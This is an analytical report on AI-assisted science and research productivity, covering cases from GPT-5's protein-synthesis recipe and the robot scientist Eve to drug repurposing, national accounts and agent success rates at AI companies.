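| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 began without data; staff changed some stock solutions to reduce noise |
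| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Better cell extract, different DNA, internet access, analysis software, more detailed data, and the paper with the rival recipe |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Largely the same approach |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Scoring of GPT-5's reasoning against criteria from experts |

Performance jumped in round 3, when at least six things changed at once. The team did not run an ordinary statistical optimiser on the same budget, a comparison that would have shown what a general-purpose model adds. The $698 comes from the other group's published figures, so differences between the two laboratories may also explain some of the gap.

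About half of the saving came from a higher yield and half from a lower cost per litre. The older recipe cost $1,676 per litre and made 2.4 grams of protein, while Ginkgo's cost about $1,280 per litre and made 3.04 grams, or $422 per gram. Roughly four-fifths of the reduction in cost per litre came from using less cell extract and DNA, and Ginkgo's standard protocol fixed the amounts of both. GPT-5 probably contributed mainly by getting a good yield from this leaner mixture, with help from the staff who had improved the extract.

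GPT-5 did have some good ideas. Before it had access to the rival paper, it suggested several cheap ingredients that turned out to be essential to that paper's recipe. It also noted early in its laboratory notebook that copies of the same mixture gave very different yields, with a standard deviation above 40% of the average. Staff diluted some ingredients so that the machines could dispense them more accurately and replaced others that were forming solids, and the typical standard deviation fell to 17% of the average. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so repetition alone would have needed more than five times as many wells for the same improvement.

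Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. In one, GPT-5 got a unit conversion wrong and filled every well with only two sugars. The error rate was low partly because of the checking program. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed because some failed the check.

The experiment also gives an example of a "partially informative" test. The robots screened mixtures in shallow wells, but the headline cost comes from tests that staff ran by hand in small tubes, which let in more oxygen. Of the six finalists, the mixture that was cheapest in tubes had the lowest yield in the wells, so a search that used only the well yields would have ranked it last.

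When the team tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, a standard test clearly showed six and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system, and that people had to handle the ingredients and improve the protocols. Both companies sell what the experiment demonstrates, but they published enough detail for outsiders to see these limits.

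### Eve: nine hypotheses about yeast

Improving a recipe is engineering, whereas the robot scientists Adam and Eve come from what King treats as a separate tradition, in which the machine tests explanations. According to *Genesis* (2024), Eve's most significant earlier finding was that triclosan, an antimicrobial ingredient in toothpaste, blocks an enzyme in malaria parasites.

In 2026 King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden published *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues), a study using an updated Eve. The process used older methods at the start and language models in the middle. The researchers put about 60,000 facts about baker's yeast into a database. A logic-based program looked for patterns in the facts, and a statistical model linked those patterns to measured levels of amino acids in yeast cells. This produced 1,933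 hypotheses, including one that yeast cells with less of the amino acid arginine resist caffeine better.

GPT-4o agents turned the chosen hypotheses into experiments. One agent wrote several plans, a second picked the best, and a third converted it into a machine-readable file. A person checked the plan for safety. Robots then prepared the yeast with different doses of the amino acid and the harmful chemical, and grew it for 20 hours while an instrument tracked its growth. Another measured the substances inside the cells. Each experiment had a control, usually a different amino acid that the statistical model didn't link to the effect.

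The team assessed nine hypotheses, eight with new experiments and one with data it already had. The effect on the yeast went in the predicted direction in three cases and in the opposite direction in three, and the other three showed no clear effect. Half of the clear effects were therefore in the predicted direction, which is what chance would give on average, though six cases are far too few to judge the method. A bigger worry is that in several experiments the control amino acid, which should have done little, had at least as strong an effect as the one being tested.

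Only the caffeine hypothesis was supported at every step. Extra arginine accumulated in the cells, caffeine then slowed their growth more than before, and the control had a smaller effect. Some failed predictions were still informative. For instance, lysine protected yeast against very high sugar concentrations, although the hypothesis had implied the opposite.

The system completed the full loop once. The results of an experiment with formic acid led the software to a related substance, aminoadipate, and the next experiment found that aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid. Each substance is very toxic to yeast on its own, so the apparent protection could partly reflect a limit on how much harm the cells can show. The ninth hypothesis needed no laboratory time, because a database query found that an earlier control experiment had already tested the combination. Its results didn't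 support the prediction. Human researchers often leave failed experiments unpublished, so a database that keeps them could save other laboratories a lot of work.

Chalmers announced the study in September under the headline *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026). Brunnsåker and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they call the workflow "not fully automated". People prepared stock solutions and reference samples, carried some plates between machines, and moved files between computers that weren't connected. They didn't need to supply ideas after defining the scope, which is impressive, but the language models didn't supply the original hypotheses either. Brunnsåker and colleagues note that rule-based software could have replaced the language models in some steps, though it would have taken longer to develop. The models also struggled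 with hypotheses that combined several conditions. The study used a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a current model might well do better.

### Robin and Co-Scientist: AI ideas, human experiments

Most laboratories have nothing like Eve or Ginkgo's robots. In a simpler arrangement, AI proposes experiments and people carry them out. Robin, from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, works this way. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (*Robin*, 2025) used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

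The user gives Robin the name of a disease. For this disease, Robin's literature agents went through 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause it. A language model ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs, and the top proposal was to help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. After searching about 400 more papers, Robin suggested 30 existing drugs and ranked them the same way.

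People tested the top five on cells, and a compound called Y-27632 increased the clearing. Robin suggested a follow-up experiment on gene activity, and then a second list of drugs. People tested ten of these, and the best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already used in Japan and in the same class as Y-27632. The whole search involved about fifteen candidates, compared with Ginkgo's 36,000.

Robin's analysis of the data found that ripasudil increased clearing 7.5-fold, while a person analysing the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. These results would lead to quite different expectations about the drug. Analysts of this kind of data have to choose which cells to discard as dead or damaged, and experts make different choices. Robin can run ten separate analyses and look for a consensus, which reduces random variation between runs but won't remove an error that all ten share. So in biology,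 even the verifier's analysis of a finished experiment may need an independent check.

People did more than follow instructions. They replaced the material Robin had recommended for the test with one that was easier to get, and specialists had to write careful prompts to get reliable analyses. Robin's outlines of experiments were not detailed enough to follow step by step.

Google's Co-Scientist, a group of agents built on its Gemini model, also ranks ideas in tournaments. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked it for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Cancer specialists chose five drugs from its 30 top-ranked suggestions, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. One of the three, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit when given alone to patients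 who had been through many treatments, so the system proposed using it earlier in the disease.

The team then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It acted on one line of leukaemia cells at an eighteenth of the dose that affected non-cancerous cells. Two other leukaemia lines needed a higher dose than the non-cancerous cells, so KIRA6 looks promising for some forms of the disease at most. In a separate study, *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, two of the three types of drug that Co-Scientist recommended reduced scarring in laboratory-grown liver tissue.

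Those are high hit rates for drug research, but experts had filtered the leukaemia suggestions first. A fairer test of the ranking would include drugs that the system had placed low and drugs that specialists had picked without it. Elemento, in a commentary that Clinical Laboratory International reports, also pointed out that the successful hypotheses from both systems largely recombine facts already in the literature. For example, Robin's search had found a paper showing that Y-27632, its first hit, helps such cells clear debris. Recombining known facts can still be very useful, because no person can read everything and a drug with a known safety record is a good place to start. The candidates still need clinical trials.

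### Can a model teach hands-on skill?

Trained scientists tested Robin's and Co-Scientist's ideas. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with beginners. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work alone through a demanding set of biology tasks. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of the time. The researchers were mainly concerned with misuse, but the results are also evidence of how much of laboratory work a model can convey in words and pictures.

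Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core workflow (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). With only nine successes in total, the trial couldn't have detected even a sizeable effect. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

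These models probably helped beginners a little with getting started but didn't turn them into competent experimenters. The models are now more than a year old, and newer ones are much better, so we can't infer much from the trial about what a beginner could do today. But the same models had done very well on written biology tests, so the trial does show why high scores on such tests are weak evidence of practical benefit.

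### Materials: the A-Lab dispute and later work

Experiments on inorganic materials seem easier to automate than experiments on living cells, because a robot can mix powders, heat them in a furnace and examine the product with X-rays without having to keep anything alive. In November 2023 the A-Lab's team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made 41 "novel compounds" out of 58 targets in 17 days of continuous work.

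Other researchers doubted that the A-Lab had identified its compounds correctly, and also that the compounds were new. X-rays scatter off a crystal in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and the lab's software identified each product from its pattern. But different crystals can give very similar patterns, so a match doesn't always prove that the intended compound is there.

About two years later, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published *Author Correction*. They had re-examined the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, with the other four inconclusive. They dropped the forty-first compound because the software's training data had included it by mistake. That lowers the success rate from 71% to about 63%, which is still good for a robot working mostly unattended. The correction weakened the claim of novelty more. The team explained that they had meant new to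 the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The original paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

So the robots had mostly made what they set out to make, and the problem was what people claimed about it. The GPT-5 announcement about Erdős problems went wrong in a similar way, but with the A-Lab, experts also had to argue about what the lab had made, whereas a mathematician can at least be sure which theorem a proof establishes.

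The A-Lab has since added a custom AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next experiments. Sisson reported in June 2026 that the laboratory goes through experiments at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, with people setting the direction and refining the machines. This measures the pace of experiments, and useful materials needn't arrive 100 times as fast. It does make Ceder's ambition, an AI that "acts like a scientist", easier to test, because the agent gets many more results to learn from. (Gerbrand Ceder runs the A-Lab.)

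Automation has also reached process chemistry, the stage between discovery and the factory, where chemists work out how to make a drug or pesticide reliably in larger amounts. This takes a lot of repetitive work. The 2026 University of Liverpool paper *Meet the indefatigable mobile robotic process chemist!* describes a mobile robot that moves between stations for making, purifying and analysing a compound. The platform combines standard industrial tools with purpose-built devices, so a company could in principle automate this work without replacing all its equipment.

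Language models can make such equipment easier to use, but giving a robot valid instructions doesn't guarantee a finished experiment. AutoLabs, which turns a chemist's plain-language request into commands for laboratory machines, was tested on five experiments of increasing difficulty. The final version loaded its instructions successfully every time for the first four. R&D World reports that the complete physical robot fully carried out two of the five.

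## Why do consumers see so little of it?

Ginkgo's cheaper protein recipe and PSI's proof about polynomials are real results, but neither changes anything in a supermarket or a doctor's surgery. Even when research with AI leads to something people want, they can easily miss AI's part in it, for several unrelated reasons. Some of these reasons will fade as products reach the market, but those that come from how companies guard their work and how statisticians measure it could last much longer.

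### Research reaches people inside other products

Hardly anyone buys research directly; people buy products and services such as phones, medicines and train tickets, and research is one input among many. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) gives the example of GPS, which needs Einstein's theory of relativity to keep its atomic clocks aligned. Millions of drivers rely on relativity every day without thinking about it, and they'll probably treat AI's contributions the same way. Manyika reports that more than 3.3 million scientists in over 190 countries have used AlphaFold's predicted protein structures, but a patient who takes a drug that started from one of those structures won't see AlphaFold named on the packet.

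Price cuts are also easy to miss. If research makes up 5% of the price of a battery and AI halves the cost of that research, the battery gets at most 2.5% cheaper. A swing in the price of lithium could hide that cut.

Scientific discoveries also take years to reach consumers. Drugs take 10 to 15 years on average to get from the discovery of a biological target to US approval, according to OpenAI, so a drug for a target that an AI agent finds in 2026 might reach pharmacies between 2036 and 2041. Discoveries in basic physics can take even longer. Physicists laid the foundations of quantum mechanics early in the twentieth century, Bell Labs built the first working transistor in 1947, and most people didn't own a computer until decades after that.

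Software improvements can arrive much sooner, since a company can install better code as soon as it passes its tests. But many of them are invisible to users. When AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources, people using Google Search presumably noticed nothing.

### About one ChatGPT user in 700

Few people use AI for research, so few others see it done. In January 2026, OpenAI counted nearly 1.3 million weekly ChatGPT users who sent almost 8.4 million messages a week on advanced topics in science and mathematics. A message counted as advanced if it was oriented towards research and answering it well took graduate-level or research-level expertise.

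OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) gives the closest official total, more than 900 million weekly users at the end of February. On that basis, the advanced group was about 0.14% of users, or one in 700. Someone who knows 150 random ChatGPT users would have about a 20% chance of knowing anyone in the group. For most people the chance is lower, because scientists tend to know other scientists.

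The share of messages is even smaller. Panto, a software company that collects usage statistics, cites an OpenAI paper that counted 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025. Advanced science and mathematics would be about 0.05% of that, or one in 2,100. The science and mathematics count is from January, six months later, and ChatGPT grew in between, so the true share that month was probably lower.

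Research may also have become a smaller share of ChatGPT use during 2025, even as more researchers took it up. OpenAI's count of advanced messages rose 47%, from 5.7 million a week to nearly 8.4 million, while ChatGPT's weekly users, by Panto's figures, grew from roughly 300 million to more than 800 million. Research's share fell unless the average user started sending far fewer messages.

None of this means that scientists are avoiding AI. OpenAI cites a UNESCO figure that only about 0.1% of the world's population are scientists, so a share of 0.14% is roughly what one would expect if they used ChatGPT about as much as everyone else. (The two groups don't match exactly, because OpenAI's includes students and engineers.)

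Message counts also understate how much research AI does. An agent that works on a proof for three hours may need only one message from a person, the same as a request for a birthday poem. A lot of research use happens outside the ordinary chat product. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers only consumer plans, which leaves out Codex, the company's coding agent, and the versions of ChatGPT it sells to businesses and universities. OpenAI acknowledges that the report understates use at work and in education as a result. Research's share of computing power would be larger than its share of messages, which is one in 2,100, but there's no good public figure for how much larger.

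### The old answers were good enough

Most people ask AI systems questions that older models could already handle. Anthropic sorted conversations with Claude in 2026 by what people got out of them, and the most common results were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Requests for recipes, which benefit little from a model's ability to prove theorems, were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average.

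Suppose an older model answers 97 out of 100 everyday questions well and a new one answers 99. The new model gives two-thirds fewer bad answers, which is a big technical improvement. But a person who asks ten questions a week will get, on average, only one fewer bad answer every five weeks, and might not have noticed that the answer was bad.

The change has been far larger on hard questions. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which experts scored 65%. OpenAI reported 93% for GPT-5.2 Pro on a version called GPQA Diamond, and that model is now about a year old. Only people who ask such questions have much chance of noticing the difference, and a non-expert who asked one couldn't tell the right answer from a plausible wrong one.

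Many people don't use the strongest model available. Opus, the most capable group of Claude models in Anthropic's data, served 54% of sessions in the coding product Claude Code but only 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's products for more general work. Price and usage limits probably explain part of that gap, but it also fits the idea that a cheaper model is good enough for most conversations. In its February announcement, OpenAI listed faster responses, higher reliability, stronger safety and more consistent performance as the improvements that people feel immediately, but did not include the ability to do research.

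### Companies keep their research to themselves

Businesses do most of their research in-house, where outsiders can't see it. According to *Measuring R&D in the National Economic Accounting System* (Crawford, Lee and colleagues, 2014), American businesses invested $214 billion in research and development in 2009, not counting software. They produced $97 billion of it directly for their own use. Another $76 billion came from their own headquarters, laboratories and subsidiaries, though the US Bureau of Economic Analysis formally counts this research as purchased. Together, these made up 81% of the total. The figures are old, but companies still have the same reasons to keep research in-house.

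A company that finds a better electrolyte with an AI agent has little to gain from explaining how. The explanation might help a competitor, and customers care about the battery. AI developers have a further layer of secrecy, because they can use a model internally for months before the public hears of it. PSI's proof, for instance, came from an Anthropic model that the public couldn't use. Outsiders learn about such cases when a company chooses to announce them, so the public record leans towards successes and towards companies that want publicity. (Regulators have the same difficulty, with more at stake.)

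Sometimes the company doesn't know either. In a government survey covering 2022, 24.6% of US companies couldn't say whether they used AI, up from 6.7% in 2018 (Highfill and Samuels, 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*). The question's wording changed between surveys, which may account for some of the rise. But software suppliers increasingly build AI into products that companies already have, where managers can easily miss it.

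### How national accounts record research

Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up what a country produces, so it might include what shoppers can't see. Since 2013 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has counted research and development in GDP as an investment, much like a new machine. BEA values investments at their market price where possible. Nobody sells in-house research, so BEA instead adds up what it cost to produce, including salaries, materials and the use of equipment.

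This gives odd results when research gets cheaper. Imagine that the battery company normally spends $10 million to find one good electrolyte, and that AI halves the cost. The company can either pocket the saving or spend it on finding a second electrolyte:

| | Before AI | With AI, same research | With AI, same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good electrolytes found | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Investment in the national accounts | $10 million | $5 million | $10 million |
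| Value at the old cost per electrolyte | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |

Suppose AI halves the cost of a company's $10 million research program. If the company does the same research for $5 million, measured investment falls by half even though the company discovers just as much. GDP also falls by $5 million, unless the people and money that AI has freed produce something else. If the company still spends $10 million, the national accounts show no change even though it discovers twice as much.

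Statisticians normally deal with falling costs by adjusting for prices. If televisions get 50% cheaper and people spend the same on them, a price index shows that people are buying twice as many. For research, however, Crawford and colleagues explain that prices are mostly unobservable, partly because every project is different. BEA therefore starts from the growth in the cost of the inputs and subtracts productivity growth in the economy as a whole:

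growth in the price of research = growth in input costs − economy-wide productivity growth

If input costs rise 4% and productivity rises 1%, the price of research rises 3%. The result is the same whether AI has halved the cost of an electrolyte or had no effect, because the formula doesn't measure what researchers found. In 2025 the official price of research in the US rose 3.7%, according to the *Gross Domestic Product* data series on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. That figure reflects changes in the cost of salaries and supplies, but shows very little about whether discoveries got cheaper.

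The choice of price index matters a lot. BEA once experimented with an index based on the prices of products from research-intensive industries. That index fell in an average year, while the input-cost index BEA adopted for businesses rises by about 2% a year. Nonprofit research is no easier to value. BEA measures the services of nonprofit institutions, including research institutes and private universities, by the cost of providing them, and also adjusts them with input prices.

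Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* puts private spending on research and development (R&D) in the US at about $1 trillion a year. If AI made all of this R&D 10% more productive without changing what firms spend, the accounts would miss roughly $100 billion of research output a year, or about 0.3% of GDP. The adjustment for economy-wide productivity would recover some of that. The error is worth fixing, but it's too small to make a booming economy look stagnant.

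The benefits of a discovery eventually enter GDP, when factories make better batteries or make the same ones with less work, but the GDP figures don't show that they came from the discovery. They become part of total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, which also includes the effects of better management, measurement errors and everything else left over.

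Economists once faced a similar puzzle about computers. In 1987 Robert Solow joked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and according to Highfill and Samuels, economists took about 13 years to agree that information technology had contributed a great deal to US growth. The delay was partly because the growth itself took time and partly because the statistics had to improve. BEA, for example, only began to count software as an investment in 1999. Highfill and Samuels treat 2022 as the earliest year AI could have started to affect the whole economy, so a wait of the same length would last until 2035. Their early estimates, using data up to 2023, associate AI with higher productivity, but the result weakens under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

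#### Counting the AI industry

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's accounts also have no product category solely for AI, although their tables separately track three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026, *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*). In 2019 a government survey asked companies about their spending on AI research, and 2,590 reported some, but later surveys haven't asked consistently.

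BEA's director, Vipin Arora, promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of 2026. As Arora (2026) describes them, they estimate the production of AI, including data centres, algorithms and energy. They will help economists see how much the country spends on building AI, but not what a drug company, for example, discovered with it.

Even a perfect count of AI sales could be misleading. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, compares AI to computer chips. Each generation of chips cost far less per unit of performance than the one before, so chips remained a modest share of GDP while the computing they provided grew enormously. Statisticians can correct for this when they can measure quality, as they can with a chip's speed. Brookings' *Counting AI* argues that they struggle to do so for AI systems that firms adapt for themselves. If a system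 becomes twice as useful while its recorded cost stays flat, the national accounts understate real output. Discoveries are even harder to measure because there is no unit for them.

#### The Nvidia gap is a different problem

Another gap in the GDP figures is easy to confuse with their treatment of research. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (August 2026) estimates that official statistics understated US GDP growth over the previous year by about 0.3 percentage points, because they miss value from "fabless" chipmakers, which design chips and pay other companies to manufacture them. Nvidia accounts for most of this gap.

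Epoch AI illustrates the problem with invented prices. Nvidia pays a contractor in Taiwan $10,000 to make a chip, then sells it for $40,000 to a foreign company that builds servers. An American data centre buys the chip, now inside a server, for $50,000. Nvidia's design work in the US has added $30,000. GDP is domestic spending plus exports minus imports, so the accounts should show:

$50,000 + $30,000 − $50,000 = $30,000

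When a chip is designed in the US but made abroad and sold to a foreign buyer, no export appears in US trade records. The chip was never in the US, so it isn't counted as an export of goods. The buyer pays for the chip rather than a licence to the design, so no export of the design is recorded either.

Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives the usual explanation for AI's small effect on GDP, which is that America spends heavily on AI hardware but imports much of it, and imports don't count as American production. Epoch AI considers this true but incomplete, because part of what the US records as an import is American design work. If Nvidia's profits kept growing at their recent rate, GDP statistics would understate US growth by nearly two percentage points a year by the end of 2028. That estimate extends an exponential trend for more than two years, so it's better treated as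 a warning about how large the error could become than as a forecast.

A customer has already paid Nvidia's missing $30,000, and the money appears when BEA adds up incomes instead of spending. The missing value of a cheaper discovery appears in neither total because no sale reflects it. Even if BEA fixed its export records completely, the battery company's second electrolyte would still add nothing extra to either total.

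### Will the effects stay hidden?

Manyika thinks the public overlooks AI for science partly because its results reach consumers indirectly, and partly because AI's effects on jobs, education and politics are more topical and feel more immediate. When AI for science does come up, people tend to treat it as a promise for the future, although Manyika thinks society already benefits from it in health care, weather forecasting and food security.

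OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) predicted that AI would rapidly become more capable but that daily life would "still feel surprisingly constant", because the way people live has a lot of inertia. OpenAI therefore expects people to notice little change for some time, whereas Manyika describes benefits they already have but don't notice. Both Google and OpenAI sell AI, and sellers gain from claiming large benefits that are hard to see, since customers can't easily check them. The mechanisms above are real, but this is a reason to want evidence for the companies' claims.

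Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who wrote Epoch AI's article on broad automation, expect nearly the opposite for AI as a whole. They predict that its effects will be *diffuse*, meaning spread across a large share of the economy instead of concentrated in research. They also expect the effects to be *salient*, meaning highly visible to most people and often disruptive, as when many workers lose their jobs.

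Erdil and Barnett argue that the public would see AI transform offices and shops before it transformed science. They went through 14 tasks of a medical scientist in the O\*NET database and judged that only six, and only one of the five most important, can be done by abstract reasoning alone. The others involve work such as handling samples, using instruments and directing studies. An AI system that could do all of this could also do most ordinary jobs, they argue, and companies would already have used it or its predecessors to replace a large part of the workforce.

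This contradicts Manyika less directly than it seems to, because AI could be very visible in the labour market and still nearly invisible in research. The two views differ on whether AI can greatly speed up science while most people's working lives stay much the same.

#### The evidence from 2026

Some AI research got a great deal of attention in 2026, such as the mathematical results of October and November, which included the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AFP reported in *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (October 2026) that people had used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers, including an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals.

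These cases avoided most of the obstacles above. A proof or a deciphered letter is a finished result that needs no factory or clinical trial, and the people who had it wanted to publish. Readers could also understand why it mattered without following the details, because the problem was famous or the letter was two centuries old. A better electrolyte has none of these advantages. Anyone who judges AI's contribution to research by news coverage will therefore overestimate its role in mathematics and codebreaking and underestimate its role in chemistry.

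The attention also came with almost no change in most people's daily lives. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for the October results. This fits OpenAI's prediction rather well, which is more impressive because the company underestimated how fast the science would advance. In the same post, OpenAI expected AI to make only "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, but mathematics moved much faster than that.

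Manyika's claim about public awareness is harder to judge. Manyika made it before the autumn's headlines and gives no survey figures to support it. Nobody seems to have tested it directly by asking a representative sample whether AI helps, say, produce their weather forecasts or develop new medicines. Polls on whether people like or fear AI don't measure this awareness, since someone can hold a strong opinion about AI without knowing that chemists use it.

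On Erdil and Barnett's point, AI is already widely used. CTV News reported that OpenAI's models had passed a billion active users. According to Brookings, nearly 26% of American workers in a Gallup panel used AI daily or several times a week in late 2025. TechInformed reports that just over 21% of US businesses used it in the second quarter of 2026.

AI's effects are much less visible than its use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, which few customers or employees would notice. Workers who use AI heavily expect more. In an Anthropic survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users, over a third thought AI would be able to do most or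 nearly all of their work tasks within a year. The respondents were far from typical, since about 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers.

So the waves of disruption that Erdil and Barnett predicted had not reached most firms by the time of that survey, while AI was already solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary jobs will be automated first, but it isn't conclusive, because mathematics is about as close to pure abstract reasoning as research gets, and their own argument implies that such work should be among the easiest to automate. The medical scientist's job is a better test, and ordinary jobs could still be automated before it, as they predict. If new treatments start arriving at several times the usual rate while most offices look the way they do now, Erdil and Barnett will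 have been wrong about what people see first.

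## How much does AI speed up software engineering and AI research?

If AI speeds up any technical work, it should speed up programming and AI research first. Both happen almost entirely on computers, tests can check much of the code, and AI companies keep detailed records of how their staff use the strongest models. But the size of the speedup depends greatly on what one measures. Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. A month later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

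### Code and agent hours

Anthropic also reported in the filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). This figure describes how people work but doesn't measure a speed-up. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day and now writes 10 while Claude writes 90 produces as much code as before.

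The 45-fold figure measures only growth in the amount of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had put the increase at eightfold for the second quarter, counting the lines that a typical engineer merged into the shared codebase, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". If both figures count the same thing, code per engineer grew more than fivefold in a single quarter, and it's hard to believe that engineers became five times as useful in that time.

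One reason for the gap is that when code becomes easier to write, people write code that wasn't worth the effort before. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid someone to spend four years on them, so four years' salary is a poor guide to their value.

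Thomas Kwa of METR argues that an eightfold rise in code implies a much smaller gain in research. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, and each result needs fixed amounts of code and other work, even instant coding could only double the number of results, and the amount of code would also double. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that researchers now write much more code for each result. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the modelling, and nobody knows how much of the extra code is useful.

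In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. This ratio can overstate or understate how much work agents do. A researcher who runs four agents for 6.2 hours each reaches 3.1 even if they produce nothing useful, while an agent may do in ten minutes what takes a person all day. Still, the use of agents grew quickly, since until June they ran for fewer hours in total than people worked.

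Spending has grown even faster. The median OpenAI researcher used over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That growth fits the estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day. But spending is a weak guide to results. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that median use rose 56-fold among researchers between November 2025 and June 2026. It also rose 32-fold among customer support staff, though the number of complaints they resolved presumably rose by less.

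### How often agents finish the job

A success rate is more informative than running time because it counts only finished work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported how often its agents completed tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They completed an estimated 46% of these tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

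These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. The headline of The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) omits this, though the article includes it. Researchers probably keep many tasks that they expect an agent to fail. As agents improve, people hand over harder tasks, which lowers the success rate. So the rise from 23% to 46% could overstate or understate how much the agents improved.

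In the method OpenAI described in September, an AI classifier estimated how long a person would need for each task and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably removed many open-ended ones. Of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed in the previous six months, over half needed at least one human intervention.

A simple example gives a sense of how much time these success rates could save. Imagine a task that takes a person three hours. Explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour, and if the agent fails, the person has to do the whole task after all. With a success rate of p, the average time in hours is:

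0.5 + (1 − p) × 3

| Success rate | Average time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (all such tasks, March) | 2.8 hours | 1.07 times |
| 46% (all such tasks, October) | 2.1 hours | 1.4 times |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 1.1 hours | 2.7 times |
| 25% (serving code) | 2.75 hours | 1.09 times |

The half-hour is an invented figure, and the results depend heavily on it. If explaining and checking took two hours, an agent with a 46% success rate would make the person slower, at 3.6 hours per task. But the true savings may be larger than in the table, because a failed attempt often produces something useful and the person can do other work while the agent runs.

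Anthropic found that Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks in its coding product in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. The 76% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because the companies sort tasks differently and each relies on an AI judge.

Claude does best when someone has already defined what counts as success. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as speed-ups of real training, because the starting code left a lot of room for improvement.

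In a more open-ended project, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weaker AI model supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the winning method didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

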